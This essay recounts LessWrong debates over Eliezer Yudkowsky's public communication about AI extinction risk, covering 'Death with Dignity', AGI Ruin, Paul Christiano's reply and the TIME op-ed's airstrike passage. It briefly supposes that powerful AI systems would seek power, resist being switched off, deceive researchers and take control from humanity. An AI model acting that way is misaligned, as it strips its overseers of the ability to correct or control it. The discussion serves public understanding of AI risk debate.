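# How LessWrong rationalists debated Eliezer Yudkowsky's public communication style

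## Yudkowsky, LessWrong and what the argument is about

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who believes that advanced artificial intelligence, if built with anything like present methods, will almost certainly kill everyone. He says so publicly and bluntly, with very little hedging. Since 2022, users of LessWrong, an internet forum he founded, have argued about whether this style helps or hurts efforts to prevent that outcome. Many of the critics share much of his fear, so the argument is mostly among people with the same goal.

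Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, left school in the eighth grade because of chronic illness and did not attend high school or college. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up AI development. He soon came to think that a machine much smarter than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and the institute began working on that danger instead. Researchers now use the term "alignment problem" for the challenge of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. The institute took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

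Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. Its official subject is human rationality, including how to reason well under uncertainty and how to catch one's own biases, and its regular users are called rationalists. Many of them found the site through the "Sequences", his long series of essays on these themes. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score, called karma, shows what those voters approved of but is poor evidence of how a senator or a chip designer would react to the same words.

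For most of its life MIRI did technical research. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled that Nate Soares, now its president, had earlier judged that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI said that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research, and that speaking candidly was a way to bring its main ideas into the Overton window, the range of policies people can raise in public without being ridiculed. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that its staff had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Complaints about how Yudkowsky talks, which once concerned the manners of a research institute's founder, now concern the institute's main work.

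### The claim and where he has made it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives his reasons for expecting it to be fatal. His bar for success is low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some world-changing piece of engineering with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he does not ask for perfect values or a proof of safety. He thinks even this is out of reach, mainly because engineers would have to succeed on what he calls the first critical try. They can repair a weak system after it fails a test, but nobody would be left to learn from the failure of a system strong enough to kill everyone. He also argues that it would not be enough for one careful laboratory to hold back, because several others would have the same destructive capability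 about two years after the leader.

Yudkowsky writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thinks alignment is possible, but that nobody is on course to learn what that textbook would contain soon enough. Rationalists often summarize such views with P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky's is close to 100%. People who take the danger seriously can still have very different estimates, and much of the debate described below depends on that difference.

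The statements in dispute are these:

- **April 2022:** In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a LessWrong post that appeared on April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should try to die with slightly more dignity.
- **June 2022:** *AGI Ruin* gave LessWrong readers a numbered list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone.
- **March 2023:** TIME published his op-ed demanding an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which states should be willing to enforce by airstrike.
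- **2023:** Yudkowsky took the warning to podcast audiences and gave a short TED talk, which MIRI's strategy update later recommended to newcomers.
- **September 2025:** He and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and promoted it in interviews, a kind of publicity that, according to the discussion of its fundraiser, MIRI (2025) had never tried before.

### The dispute of 2010

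As early as August 2010, a graduate student in pure mathematics argued in a LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, that the way Yudkowsky talked had increased existential risk. This term means the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent ruin.

The argument is that a listener who hears a claim that sounds incredible thinks less of the speaker. If the listener also knows the speaker as a champion of reducing existential risk, some of that disapproval extends to the cause. This happens whether or not the claim is true, because the listener usually can't check it. People who never heard the original remark then avoid the subject for fear of being associated with cranks. The student had met many clever people in graduate school who might have been useful, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible.

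The remark that caused most offence was about who would take over from Yudkowsky, not about doom. He had said that if a meteorite hit him, his colleague Michael Vassar would become responsible for "seeing the planet through to safety", and another colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of recognising a second Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* said this sounded like a claim to be worth more to humanity than virtually anyone alive, and people are quick to resent a bid for status they think undeserved. It advised donors to withhold money until the institute required its staff to take more care.

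Commenters disputed the assumption that Yudkowsky had only one audience to please. One replied that a speaker can always shape a statement for one group and lose another that matters more. If Yudkowsky had kept quiet about his stranger beliefs, this commenter argued, people would have asked what he really thought, and the readers those beliefs attracted might never have come. Another recalled wincing during his online video debates, sure that he was about to back-pedal, but then he answered the awkward question directly and sounded reasonable. A third wanted a few very good allies rather than many lukewarm ones, and so cared more about the effect on the top five per cent of listeners than on the average listener.

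The student granted that some people had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. The claim was about the writing's average effect, and about people the forum tended to undervalue, who were impatient with odd-sounding ideas but very good at getting things done. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the institute, accepted that the writing had done some harm to the cause's reputation but judged its overall effect positive. Nobody had measurements, so the student was generalising from acquaintances in mathematics and the commenters from themselves. The commenters were a biased sample, because a reader whom Yudkowsky had driven off in 2009 was not on LessWrong in 2010 to say so.

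One exchange concerned honesty as well as public relations. A commenter called Vladimir_Nesov objected that people can change only how certain they appear, not how certain they are, and that changing the appearance is equivalent to lying. The student disagreed in a follow-up that October, *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, arguing that speakers who give their reasons before their conclusion come across as less confident than those who open with the conclusion, without having lied. That seems right, but it would not justify someone who believes extinction is nearly certain in calling it merely possible.

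The follow-up mostly lists the student's own mistakes, including several that the first post had complained about. The student had begun a series of criticisms during the institute's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to answer, and had expressed very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving any reasons. Readers took the criticism for hostility. Long conversations with Shulman then showed the student that the criticism rested partly on mistaken beliefs about the institute.

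In February 2014 the student added a note to the top of *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. The student wrote that the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI at that time. The post therefore shouldn't be treated as a lasting judgment of MIRI, but the note doesn't clear MIRI of later criticism either, because it describes a research institute in 2014, a decade before MIRI made public communication its priority.

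### Four complaints

Critics make at least four separate complaints about Yudkowsky's "communication style," though commenters in the later threads often treat it as one thing to be for or against.

One complaint is that Yudkowsky is too bleak, and that people who hear they will almost certainly fail lose the will to try or fall into despair. This could be true even if everything he says is accurate. The complaint about certainty is that his arguments may justify alarm without justifying near-certainty. It concerns the truth of his claims, so it doesn't depend on how they affect his listeners.

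The political complaint is that a proposal, or its wording, loses support that a milder version would have kept. It may frighten off potential allies or give opponents an easy quotation. It may also polarize people into opposed camps on AI risk, whether or not those camps follow party lines. This complaint is largely about optics, or how a statement looks to outsiders regardless of whether it is true, so someone who thinks the proposal entirely correct can still wish Yudkowsky had put it differently. The last complaint is that someone else would make the same case more effectively, given Yudkowsky's manner, reputation and lack of formal credentials.

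A person can hold one of these without the others. A few days after "Death with Dignity" appeared, Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, split that post into three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed, that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival (a scale on which going from a 0.1% chance to 0.2% counts about as much as going from 1% to 2%), and that the way to do so is to adopt the mindset of dying with dignity. He accepted the first two for the sake of argument. He rejected the third because he found the framing "demotivating and depressing", and so less likely to produce the effort that the second claim calls for. His alternative, playing to one's outs, comes from card games, where a losing player looks for the few cards that could still win and plays as though one of them is coming. Ladish was objecting only to the mood, not to the estimate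 of the danger or the choice of spokesman, and he allowed that other people's minds may work differently from his.

Treating the complaints as one also leads to replies that miss some of them. Yudkowsky's defenders most often appeal to candour, by which they mean publicly stating one's beliefs at full strength, whatever the audience may do with them. That is a serious answer to someone who wants him to sound less worried than he is. It doesn't answer the charge of overconfidence, because a belief can be sincere and still badly calibrated. People who object to him as the speaker may accept the message as it is and only want someone else to deliver it.

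Whether he helps or hurts also depends on who is listening. An AI researcher might take up alignment work after reading him, or might conclude that the field belongs to cranks. Regular readers of LessWrong already know the argument, so he is more likely to affect their morale and what they decide to work on. A member of the public may be hearing of the danger for the first time. An official has to consider the consequences of supporting him, apart from whether he is right. A single statement could easily do good with one of these groups and harm with another, so judging its overall effect would require some view of how much each group matters, and the commenters of 2010 had already disagreed about that.

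It also depends on the alternative, which could be silence, a hedged version from Yudkowsky himself, or a different speaker. The op-ed offers an unusually clear case because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, released a more moderate open letter the same week, asking laboratories for a six-month pause. In the LessWrong thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, one commenter reported that many users of the technology forum Hacker News suspected the letter was a manoeuvre by companies losing the race. The commenter preferred the op-ed because it was clearly no such manoeuvre, but planned to sign the letter anyway. Another commenter doubted that the op-ed would reach a wider audience, since it had not yet persuaded everyone on LessWrong.

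## Whether the 2022 essays were too bleak and too certain

Yudkowsky published both of his 2022 essays on LessWrong, where many readers already took the danger seriously. Arguments about the essays therefore concern whether they discouraged people who might have worked on the problem, and whether Yudkowsky had good enough reasons to be so sure. They have little to do with senators or newspaper readers.

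### What "Death with Dignity" proposes

The post starts from the premise that few people can work hard to double humanity's chance of survival if the doubled chance is still close to zero. Yudkowsky suggests that they stop investing their emotions in survival and aim for "dignity" instead, which he defines, half jokingly, as humanity's log odds of survival.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99, and a 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, which is slightly more than double. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, so a project that raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about one bit of dignity. A project that raised it from 50% to 67% would also earn one bit, though the gain in probability would be about seventeen times as large. Progress is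 therefore easier to see on this scale than in percentages when the chance of survival is very low.

One commenter pointed out that log odds give bad advice to anyone who maximises them literally. Suppose a gamble leaves humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, each equally likely. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the gamble's average log odds equal those of a guaranteed 0.32%, so a strict maximiser of dignity would refuse it and take the 0.5%. The answer in the thread was that dignity is a rule for the short run. A gambler who expects more bets later stakes only part of the bankroll each time, and people with poor odds should likewise collect small improvements that add up. In the long run they should still maximise the plain probability of survival, with dignity serving as a way to stay motivated.

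Yudkowsky spends much of the post warning readers not to adopt a hopeful assumption just because everyone is dead if it's false. People who do this rarely stop at one assumption. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. He expects that if anyone survives, it will be because people kept looking at their actual situation and were ready to use some unexpected piece of luck.

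He rejects desperate acts for much the same reason. He argues that schemes that break ordinary ethics usually fail and use up resources that other people might need if luck does arrive. He also tells readers not to run through the streets wailing, because that would associate the belief with people who can't control themselves. He says they shouldn't lie to keep everyone calm either, because good people who lie can no longer rely on each other's word.

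The post's April Fools' Day date confused people. It ends with an imagined reader asking whether it's all a joke, and Yudkowsky doesn't answer directly. One commenter took so long to decide whether these were his real views, or views he might hold in some worse future, that they hesitated to call the post candid. Another wondered whether to attribute the overconfidence to Yudkowsky or to his "April first identity". Two months later, *AGI Ruin* removed most of the doubt by making the same case without the joke and with the same language about dignity.

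### Effects on morale

A user called AI_WAIFU opened the best-known reply with an obscenity. AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action, helping humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU wanted a wonderful future and didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for anything less. The user also predicted that the attitude would push people into "ineffective doomerism", and complained that it was the opposite of the spirit of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel about a boy who refuses to accept death.

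Another commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout. The estimate of the danger would stay the same, and readers might lose only an accurate impression of Yudkowsky's mood. The commenter asserted, without offering evidence, that among people with accurate beliefs, those with a positive attitude do better than those with a negative one.

Neither critic disputed the probability of extinction. When someone defended the post by saying Yudkowsky had discussed the problem with dozens of people, a commenter who worked with him replied that AI_WAIFU seemed to be objecting to a claim about psychology. Yudkowsky's years of thinking about AI may make his probabilities more reliable, but that doesn't mean he knows what will get a stranger to work harder.

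The essays distressed some readers. One reported being in tears, and guessed that between 10% and 40% of AI researchers suffer a lot from thinking about such things. When someone said that facing reality doesn't have to mean feeling terrible, another reader replied that for them it did, and that they were going drinking.

A member of Scientist Rebellion, a group of climate activists, compared this with their own movement, where some activists had become too depressed to act. The movement came to see this as a primary threat to its work and devoted task forces and training programmes to it, and the activist said these were working. The activist added that people don't need optimism to find the kind of hope that makes them act. That point supports Yudkowsky's refusal to cheer people up, but the movement's experience also suggests that a movement with such a bleak message has to look after its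 members. His post offers them little beyond permission to go easier on themselves and to have a breakdown in private or with a trusted friend.

The post had the opposite effect on other readers. One wrote that it had finally convinced them that nobody knew what to do and that they should try to solve alignment themselves. Another decided they couldn't leave the problem to the experts. These commitments were sincere but small. The first planned to spend four days on alignment and expected it to remain a hobby because they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe.

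One commenter also defended the framing itself, arguing that people tend to do nothing when they believe that nothing they do has a decent chance of working. To escape this, they can change their psychology, which is very hard, or change their beliefs or their goal. The commenter reasoned that adopting a falsely hopeful belief leads to bad predictions about AI and bad plans, because people base other beliefs on it, and that changing the goal from "survive" to "improve the odds" distorts their thinking less. Another commenter noted that telling people alignment is easy may attract researchers, but it also reassures the companies building AI that someone else is handling the problem.

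Several people valued the candour but not the mood. One thought Yudkowsky was bad at dealing with outsiders and expected the post to damage relations with them and demotivate some readers, but still thought its honesty outweighed the harm. The colleague who had answered on AI_WAIFU's behalf voted for the post mainly because it encouraged people to say plainly what they thought, but wouldn't recommend its framing to everyone. This colleague argued that AI_WAIFU was guarding against losing motivation and Yudkowsky against losing touch with reality, and that because people's minds differ, readers should try both attitudes and keep whichever works.

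That is sensible advice for a reader, but it helps a writer less. The founder of a forum can't give each reader the version that suits them, and those who react worst may be the least able to choose another attitude.

The LessWrong post *Death and Desperation* argued that people who feel threatened and out of options start to find violence attractive, and that "do something", a common exhortation on the forum, could become a war cry. An anxious and isolated reader might decide that bombing a data centre was the only hope left. Yudkowsky had argued against rash acts at length and with good reasons, but a reader could accept his estimate of the danger without accepting his ethics. Some commenters under "Death with Dignity" were already asking about risky last-ditch strategies. One of them was told that if they did something bad, everyone would almost certainly die anyway, and they would only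 have hurt the people still watching for a way out.

### What the reactions can show

These comments don't measure the post's overall effect, because they come only from people who read it and cared enough to comment, and most describe a feeling or an intention within days of reading it. Nobody in the thread followed up with the readers who resolved to work on alignment, or looked for those who left without commenting. The comments do show that the post energised some readers and hurt others, so any general claim that bleakness motivates or demotivates people looks doubtful.

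Vote scores are a limited guide to what readers thought. *Improving on the Karma System*, a LessWrong post on the weaknesses of voting, includes the complaint that a high score doesn't show whether readers found something informative, found it funny or already agreed with it. A score near zero can mean that nobody cared or that many people disagreed strongly. *Death and Desperation* had a score of minus three after five votes when one reader strongly upvoted it for raising an important point, and so few votes show almost nothing about what the forum thought.

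A payment scheme may also have affected the score of "Death with Dignity". On the morning of 1 April 2022, LessWrong's administrators announced in *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* that they would pay users a dollar for each token their writing earned from votes. The money went to writers, so ordinary readers had no direct financial reason to vote for Yudkowsky, but the scheme could still have changed how much people posted and how they voted. In *Taking Good Heart Tokens Seriously, So Help Me God*, one user warned that such payments would encourage endless comments and groups of users upvoting each other, and the administrators did accuse three users of running a voting ring.

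Nothing connects that ring with Yudkowsky's post. No published count separates normal votes from any that the scheme encouraged, so its effect on his score is unknown. *AGI Ruin* appeared in June, after the experiment.

### The certainty of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky introduces *AGI Ruin* as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He explains that he had tried several times to write something better and that the alternative was to publish nothing. The list is numbered from -3 to 43. He assumes readers already accept that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gain power and resist being switched off. He writes that anyone who doesn't accept these ideas needs a different introduction.

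In the last few items, he writes that the field of AI safety isn't being "remotely productive", because it attracts researchers who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. He says a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He worked out the dangers without prompting, and finds it hard to expect much from people who waited for someone else to persuade them. He also says that no existing plan holds up once he points out its flaws. He concedes that some of his analysis must be mistaken, but not necessarily in a way that gives more hope.

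One reader of both essays thought Yudkowsky's biggest problem was that he hadn't set out a full model. The reader wrote that such extreme rhetoric needed a step-by-step argument for doom, and that *AGI Ruin* offered plausible assertions with little support. The reader also predicted that his reputation would suffer. If the first AGIs arrived and people were still alive, AI researchers would laugh at him, however much he protested that he had never said the first one would be fatal. Alignment researchers might still have useful work to do then, but his warnings would have lost their force just when people needed them.

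The certainty also affected what people thought worth trying. In April, Yudkowsky had written that getting people to listen would not be enough, because if the careful laboratories held back, another company would destroy the world about a year later. A commenter replied that if alignment was hopeless, people should try to stop anyone from building AGI, and gave serious policy work a better than 50% chance of success. Others thought this far too optimistic. One noted that the United States had suspended federal funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, then dropped even that limited measure after three years. MIRI later placed its own hopes in governments, so the option deserved more attention than the April post gave it, though that doesn't mean the commenter's estimate was right.

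### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published the most prominent response to *AGI Ruin* on 19 June 2022. Yudkowsky had said in April that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, but he objected that Yudkowsky claimed to know too much about how this would happen and how hopeless it was to try to prevent it.

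One of Christiano's main objections was that the phrase "first critical try" understated how much researchers could learn from earlier attempts that don't kill everyone. For example, AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would let researchers study the problem. Yudkowsky agrees in *AGI Ruin* that weaker systems will provide plenty of information, but he doubts that it will apply to dangerous ones. He expects many of the worst problems to appear only when a system is already dangerous, and fixes that worked on weaker systems to fail at that point. The disagreement therefore depends on how similar the last safe systems will be to the first dangerous ones, which neither man could check in 2022.

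Christiano also accused Yudkowsky of sliding between two claims, that alignment is hard and that people can't solve it in the time available. An argument that one proposal fails supports only the claim that alignment is hard. To show that people will run out of time, a pessimist has to rule out every solution researchers might discover in the coming years, perhaps with the help of AI systems. Someone can reasonably be alarmed without showing this, but it's fair to demand it of anyone who claims to be nearly certain.

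### Whether the tone silences critics

A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment research commented on Christiano's post that they had privately written a similar list of disagreements. Yudkowsky asked why they had kept it private. Yudkowsky worried that people were waiting for Christiano to speak first, just as he thought they had waited for him to say that everybody was going to die.

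Several commenters told Yudkowsky that he was part of the reason. One said that if a revered founder writes angrily that other people's efforts are useless, most of them will stop proposing anything. Another wrote that LessWrong had become noticeably more hostile since "Death with Dignity", and blamed his example at least in part. This commenter objected to his condescension towards people who asked questions, which others had learned to copy, but didn't mind his being angry or saying that people would die.

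The student's explanation supports them only partly. When asked for the real reasons, the student ranked the effort of turning private notes into a proper post first. The second reason was the fear that readers would dismiss an unknown newcomer as self-important and shallow, and the third was the expectation that someone better known would write a better reply. The student had also been angry about *AGI Ruin* and was afraid of sounding angrier than they would later want. Yudkowsky's manner contributed to some of this, but a newcomer responding to a gentler list would still have had a lot of work to do and a reputation to protect.

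Others in the thread disagreed about how much Yudkowsky's manner should affect readers. One advised checking his claims and ignoring what he might think of the person checking them. Another replied that people do care what he thinks of them, and that anyone who wants to win has to plan for people as they are. A third found his bluntness reassuring, because a man who tries so little to impress people would probably judge an unknown person's plan on its merits.

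Christiano's post reached 950 points, the most of any post that LessWrong lists as linking to *AGI Ruin*. The forum's voters were willing to reward disagreement with its founder. But Christiano was already well known, so his score is weak evidence that a student publishing the same objections would be received as well.

### How much weight his estimate deserves

Many readers can't judge the technical arguments themselves and rely partly on people they consider experts. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that these readers should be wary of relying too much on Yudkowsky. He wrote most of the post after "Death with Dignity" and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as possible. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention, but that Yudkowsky's record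 of forecasting technology was mixed at best and that he tended to hold dramatic views too confidently.

Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to threaten extinction in the near term and thought his own team could build AGI before 2010. He was also confident that AI would advance in a sudden leap, in one place, without needing much computing power. Garfinkel treated these forecasts as evidence about Yudkowsky's present confidence. They show a habit of expecting drastic change sooner and with more confidence than events justified, which is relevant when he asks the public to accept that extinction is nearly certain. But the examples are few, and he can't have been older than about thirty when he made the forecast about 2010, so they don't prove that he is wrong now.

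After a long discussion, Garfinkel revised his position slightly. He wrote beneath *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

In the main reply to Garfinkel, his opponent agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disputed what followed from that. Garfinkel would give Yudkowsky less weight than cautious researchers who are better calibrated but propose few new ideas. His opponent preferred to correct for the overconfidence and keep listening, arguing that there are far too many possible ideas about the future of AI for anyone to examine them all, so an expert is most useful for picking out the ones worth taking seriously. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker doesn't mean someone's probabilities deserve unusual weight.

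These positions are more similar than they sound, since both let a reader study Yudkowsky's reasons while discounting his confidence. He makes that difficult in "Death with Dignity", which opens by calling it obvious that humanity won't solve alignment, so newcomers read his conclusion before any of the reasons for it.

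## Whether the TIME op-ed was honest or self-defeating

On 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky presented the same conclusion in TIME, where most readers had never heard of LessWrong. A LessWrong commenter reported hearing from a TIME staff writer that the magazine had asked him for the piece. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter because it understated the danger. He said the six-month pause it called for was better than none, but nobody had a plan for surviving that needed only six more months.

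### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over time as better algorithms got more out of the same chips. He was tempted to exempt AI trained only on biology, not on internet text, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

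Most of the argument that followed was about countries that stay outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed one of them building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was needed to reduce the risk from large training runs. He also quoted an email from his partner, whose daughter had just lost a tooth, and wrote of the grief of thinking the girl would not get to grow up. He argued that politicians would agree to something this drastic only if they understood that their own children would otherwise die.

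### The argument from candour

The commenter who gave the fullest defence of the article in the LessWrong thread began by saying that AI researchers had argued about extinction for years, while ordinary people and world leaders had no idea that there was an argument. The commenter added that many people and organisations had deliberately avoided explaining it to outsiders. The commenter stopped short of accusing anyone of lying, but thought that "the world was deceived" and that the careful wording of the open letter continued the deception.

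The defence then relies on the point that people can't weigh or reject a claim of danger until someone has told them about it. Readers of TIME might side with researchers who think alignment will be easy or AGI is far away, but now they could at least take a side. Other commenters added that people had already tried subtler strategies and these had failed. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options, and that he did not expect governments to adopt the op-ed's proposal.

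Another commenter answered the claim about public ignorance with a list of counterexamples. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew press attention to AI risk in 2014, as did Bill Gates in 2015. Barack Obama discussed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with WIRED in 2016, and his administration cited MIRI's work in a report that year. Musk warned a meeting of US governors in 2017. In 2021 Boris Johnson discussed existential risk in a speech, and the United Nations used the term in a report. The commenter also cited a 2017 study for the US Defense Department as evidence that officials had heard of the debate and that important people had dismissed it.

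That list refutes the claim that no leader knew. It doesn't show that voters knew, or that any of these leaders had heard someone who worked on the problem say that he expected everyone to die. The commenter who compiled the list also agreed that many rationalists, including MIRI, had deliberately tried to keep AI risk from becoming a prominent political issue. So the premise holds in a narrower form. AI risk was a public subject, but some insiders had mostly not made public how afraid they were.

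The charge of deception is weaker. One commenter doubted that a major outlet would have published such an article before ChatGPT, and said the letter had been toned down to attract signatories who would have refused anything stronger. Such a letter shows readers what its signatories could agree on, which doesn't require anyone to hide their views.

The claim that subtler strategies had failed needs more support than the thread gave it. MIRI's research had largely failed by its own account, but that is weak evidence that quiet persuasion had failed too. The commenter with the list thought that particular people, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had brought about some of the official attention it recorded. But nothing on the list limits AI training, so Yudkowsky could fairly reply that ten years of mentions in reports had not slowed anyone down.

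### Costs to other people

LessWrong user dxu wrote that MIRI had apparently stopped worrying about optics, and described the article as "heaving a gigantic rock through the Overton window", for good or ill. Someone who expects to lose by default has reason to try moves with unpredictable results, since a few might be better. But other alignment teams had not chosen this gamble, and dxu "at least mildly" predicted that their jobs would get harder. The article might also politicise AI risk, though dxu was unsure whether that would be bad, because governments have made at least token efforts on climate change, which is also a political issue.

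Another commenter, Anna, thought Yudkowsky was doing the simple and obvious thing rather than gambling. In Anna's view, a lot of supposedly clever manoeuvring had turned out to be stupid, and he was now telling people nearly as much of the truth as he could about something they cared about.

A third user saw no conflict between Anna's view and dxu's, and that seems right. Anna was describing Yudkowsky's intentions and dxu the possible effects on other people, and an honest act can still harm colleagues. The third user said that if people decide now that everyone worried about alignment is a crackpot, they may pay less attention later, when a more advanced system does something alarming in a test. This user thought a frightening demonstration would persuade far more people than a call for an international treaty on GPUs. Someone replied that if something frightening did happen, people would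 remember who had written the article beforehand and who had mocked it.

One commenter reported that the prevailing view inside a leading AI lab was that Yudkowsky had come across as "an unhinged lunatic". If accurate, this directly supports dxu's worry, since alignment teams at such labs have to win over the people who hold that view. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had failed to communicate, because his real disagreement with most readers was over P(doom) but the op-ed led them to argue about airstrikes instead.

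His supporters argued that an extreme position can help moderates. One thought the journalist Ezra Klein was working Yudkowsky's position into more palatable commentary. Another wrote that arguing for small steps inside the Overton window doesn't widen it quickly. A third liked the op-ed but worried about the moderate letter, arguing that after a weak proposal fails, it is embarrassing to come back with a better one.

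Someone else suggested that Yudkowsky should have cited more conventional authorities, made the piece less about himself, and given sympathetic readers something to do next. They also thought he should have left out the airstrikes and kept his demand urgent but vague, so that nobody could quote it against him. He could have made most of these changes without being less honest. But leaving out the airstrikes would have made the piece less honest, because readers who supported the vaguer version would not have known what they were supporting.

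### Whether he should have hedged

A critic who worked full time on AI risk objected that no argument was rigorous enough to justify telling the public, without any stated uncertainty, that everyone will die. The people in the earlier dispute over Yudkowsky's confidence could look up his reasons, but most TIME readers had only the article.

Another commenter asked whether the critic would demand the same of technology companies and politicians who talk about building AGI as though people will obviously still be alive afterwards. The critic said yes, at least of anyone who claimed to be certain that there was nothing to worry about. The other commenter replied that this went further than the opposite of Yudkowsky's claim, which is only that building AGI soon won't necessarily kill everyone, and that people imply this all the time without attracting complaints. The critic was willing to object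 to that too if it was expressed without any uncertainty. Satisfied that there was no double standard, the other commenter agreed that Yudkowsky should have added some disclaimers. This commenter also thought he was too disliked to be the public face of the cause.

Yudkowsky himself was inconsistent about how certain extinction was. Early in the article he calls it "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI under present conditions. By the end he writes that if people go ahead, everyone will die. He could have kept the first wording throughout and still sounded alarmed.

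The critic also thought Yudkowsky had misrepresented other insiders. Yudkowsky had called his partner's grief "the insider conversation", but his views are at the extreme end of what insiders believe, and a typical reader wouldn't know that. The reply was that readers would still end up closer to the truth, because many people building AGI privately put the risk at 5% or more and the public had no idea. That may well be so, but telling someone the risk is 5% is very different from telling them disaster is nearly certain, and a defence based on candour ought to account for the difference.

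Commenters had a similar argument over Yudkowsky's statement that nobody has any idea how to decode what goes on inside AI systems. One called it untrue because researchers had published partial explanations of how neural networks work. A defender replied that no one could write out by hand the methods that a large model has learned. Both were right, and "almost no idea" would have been accurate.

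One commenter rejected the demand for nuance, arguing that someone who thinks there may be a lion in the bush shouts a warning and saves the discussion for the campfire. Others replied that escaping from AI takes much more than a reflex, and that the bush might contain things people need. The comparison also fits a call to "stop" better than a proposal for a treaty backed by bombers, which governments would have to consider for years.

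### Whether it was a call for violence

An early commenter predicted that the airstrike passage would cause trouble but said it was not a call for violence at all, because treaties with clear limits and known penalties make fighting less likely. Another replied that it was "absolutely a call for violence", because the passage concerns countries that never signed, and bombing them would not be enforcing an agreement. This commenter added that anyone who thought such violence was justified should say so.

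Part of the dispute was over the phrase "call for violence". One commenter said that people reserve it for unusual cases and don't apply it to ordinary international relations. Another worried that it would spread as "bomb data centres unilaterally", with the treaty left out. Those who maintained the charge thought violence with official approval still counted. One argued that calling for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was plainly a call for violence, even though the war's supporters presented it as self-defence. Another, asked whether proposing the death penalty for a crime would also count, said yes.

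At least one commenter who had called the article harmful on balance, mainly because of "the call for violence", retracted this after concluding from the thread that Yudkowsky was not advocating violence. Another, who sometimes worked in a data centre, objected that Yudkowsky had proposed destroying their workplace and no AI had yet done so. Someone replied that such data centres would first be made illegal, then be given warnings, and be bombed only as a last resort.

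Yudkowsky responded on Twitter, and MIRI's copy of the article includes his notes. He argued that all law depends on force, because people who defy it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. Writers who propose laws or treaties should admit this, he said, so that honest opponents can argue that the proposal isn't worth the force. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, writing that lawful force isn't always right but that people who say they oppose violence usually don't mean that they oppose the police. He denied having proposed nuclear strikes, saying that the attack on the data centre would be conventional and that the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate.

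His distinction does separate him from anyone who would attack a laboratory on their own initiative. It helps less with the case people were arguing about, a strike on a country that hasn't signed the treaty. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and it isn't clear what would make such a strike lawful. Yudkowsky conceded that it would be extraordinary. His precedent was Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, which shows that states sometimes do this but not that the law allows it. "Call for violence" is a misleading summary of the article, but the critics were right that he was asking for more than the enforcement of a treaty.

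He also thought readers would find his meaning obvious unless others had misled them about it. A LessWrong user who otherwise found the notes useful doubted this, because some of the forum's own readers seemed to have misread the passage on their own. Another reader recalled a scene in a novel in which a passenger has to warn a stewardess, as fast as possible, that the pilot is about to make a fatal mistake. He realises he must speak slowly enough that she won't dismiss him as a hysteric.

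### Polls, a press briefing and four friends

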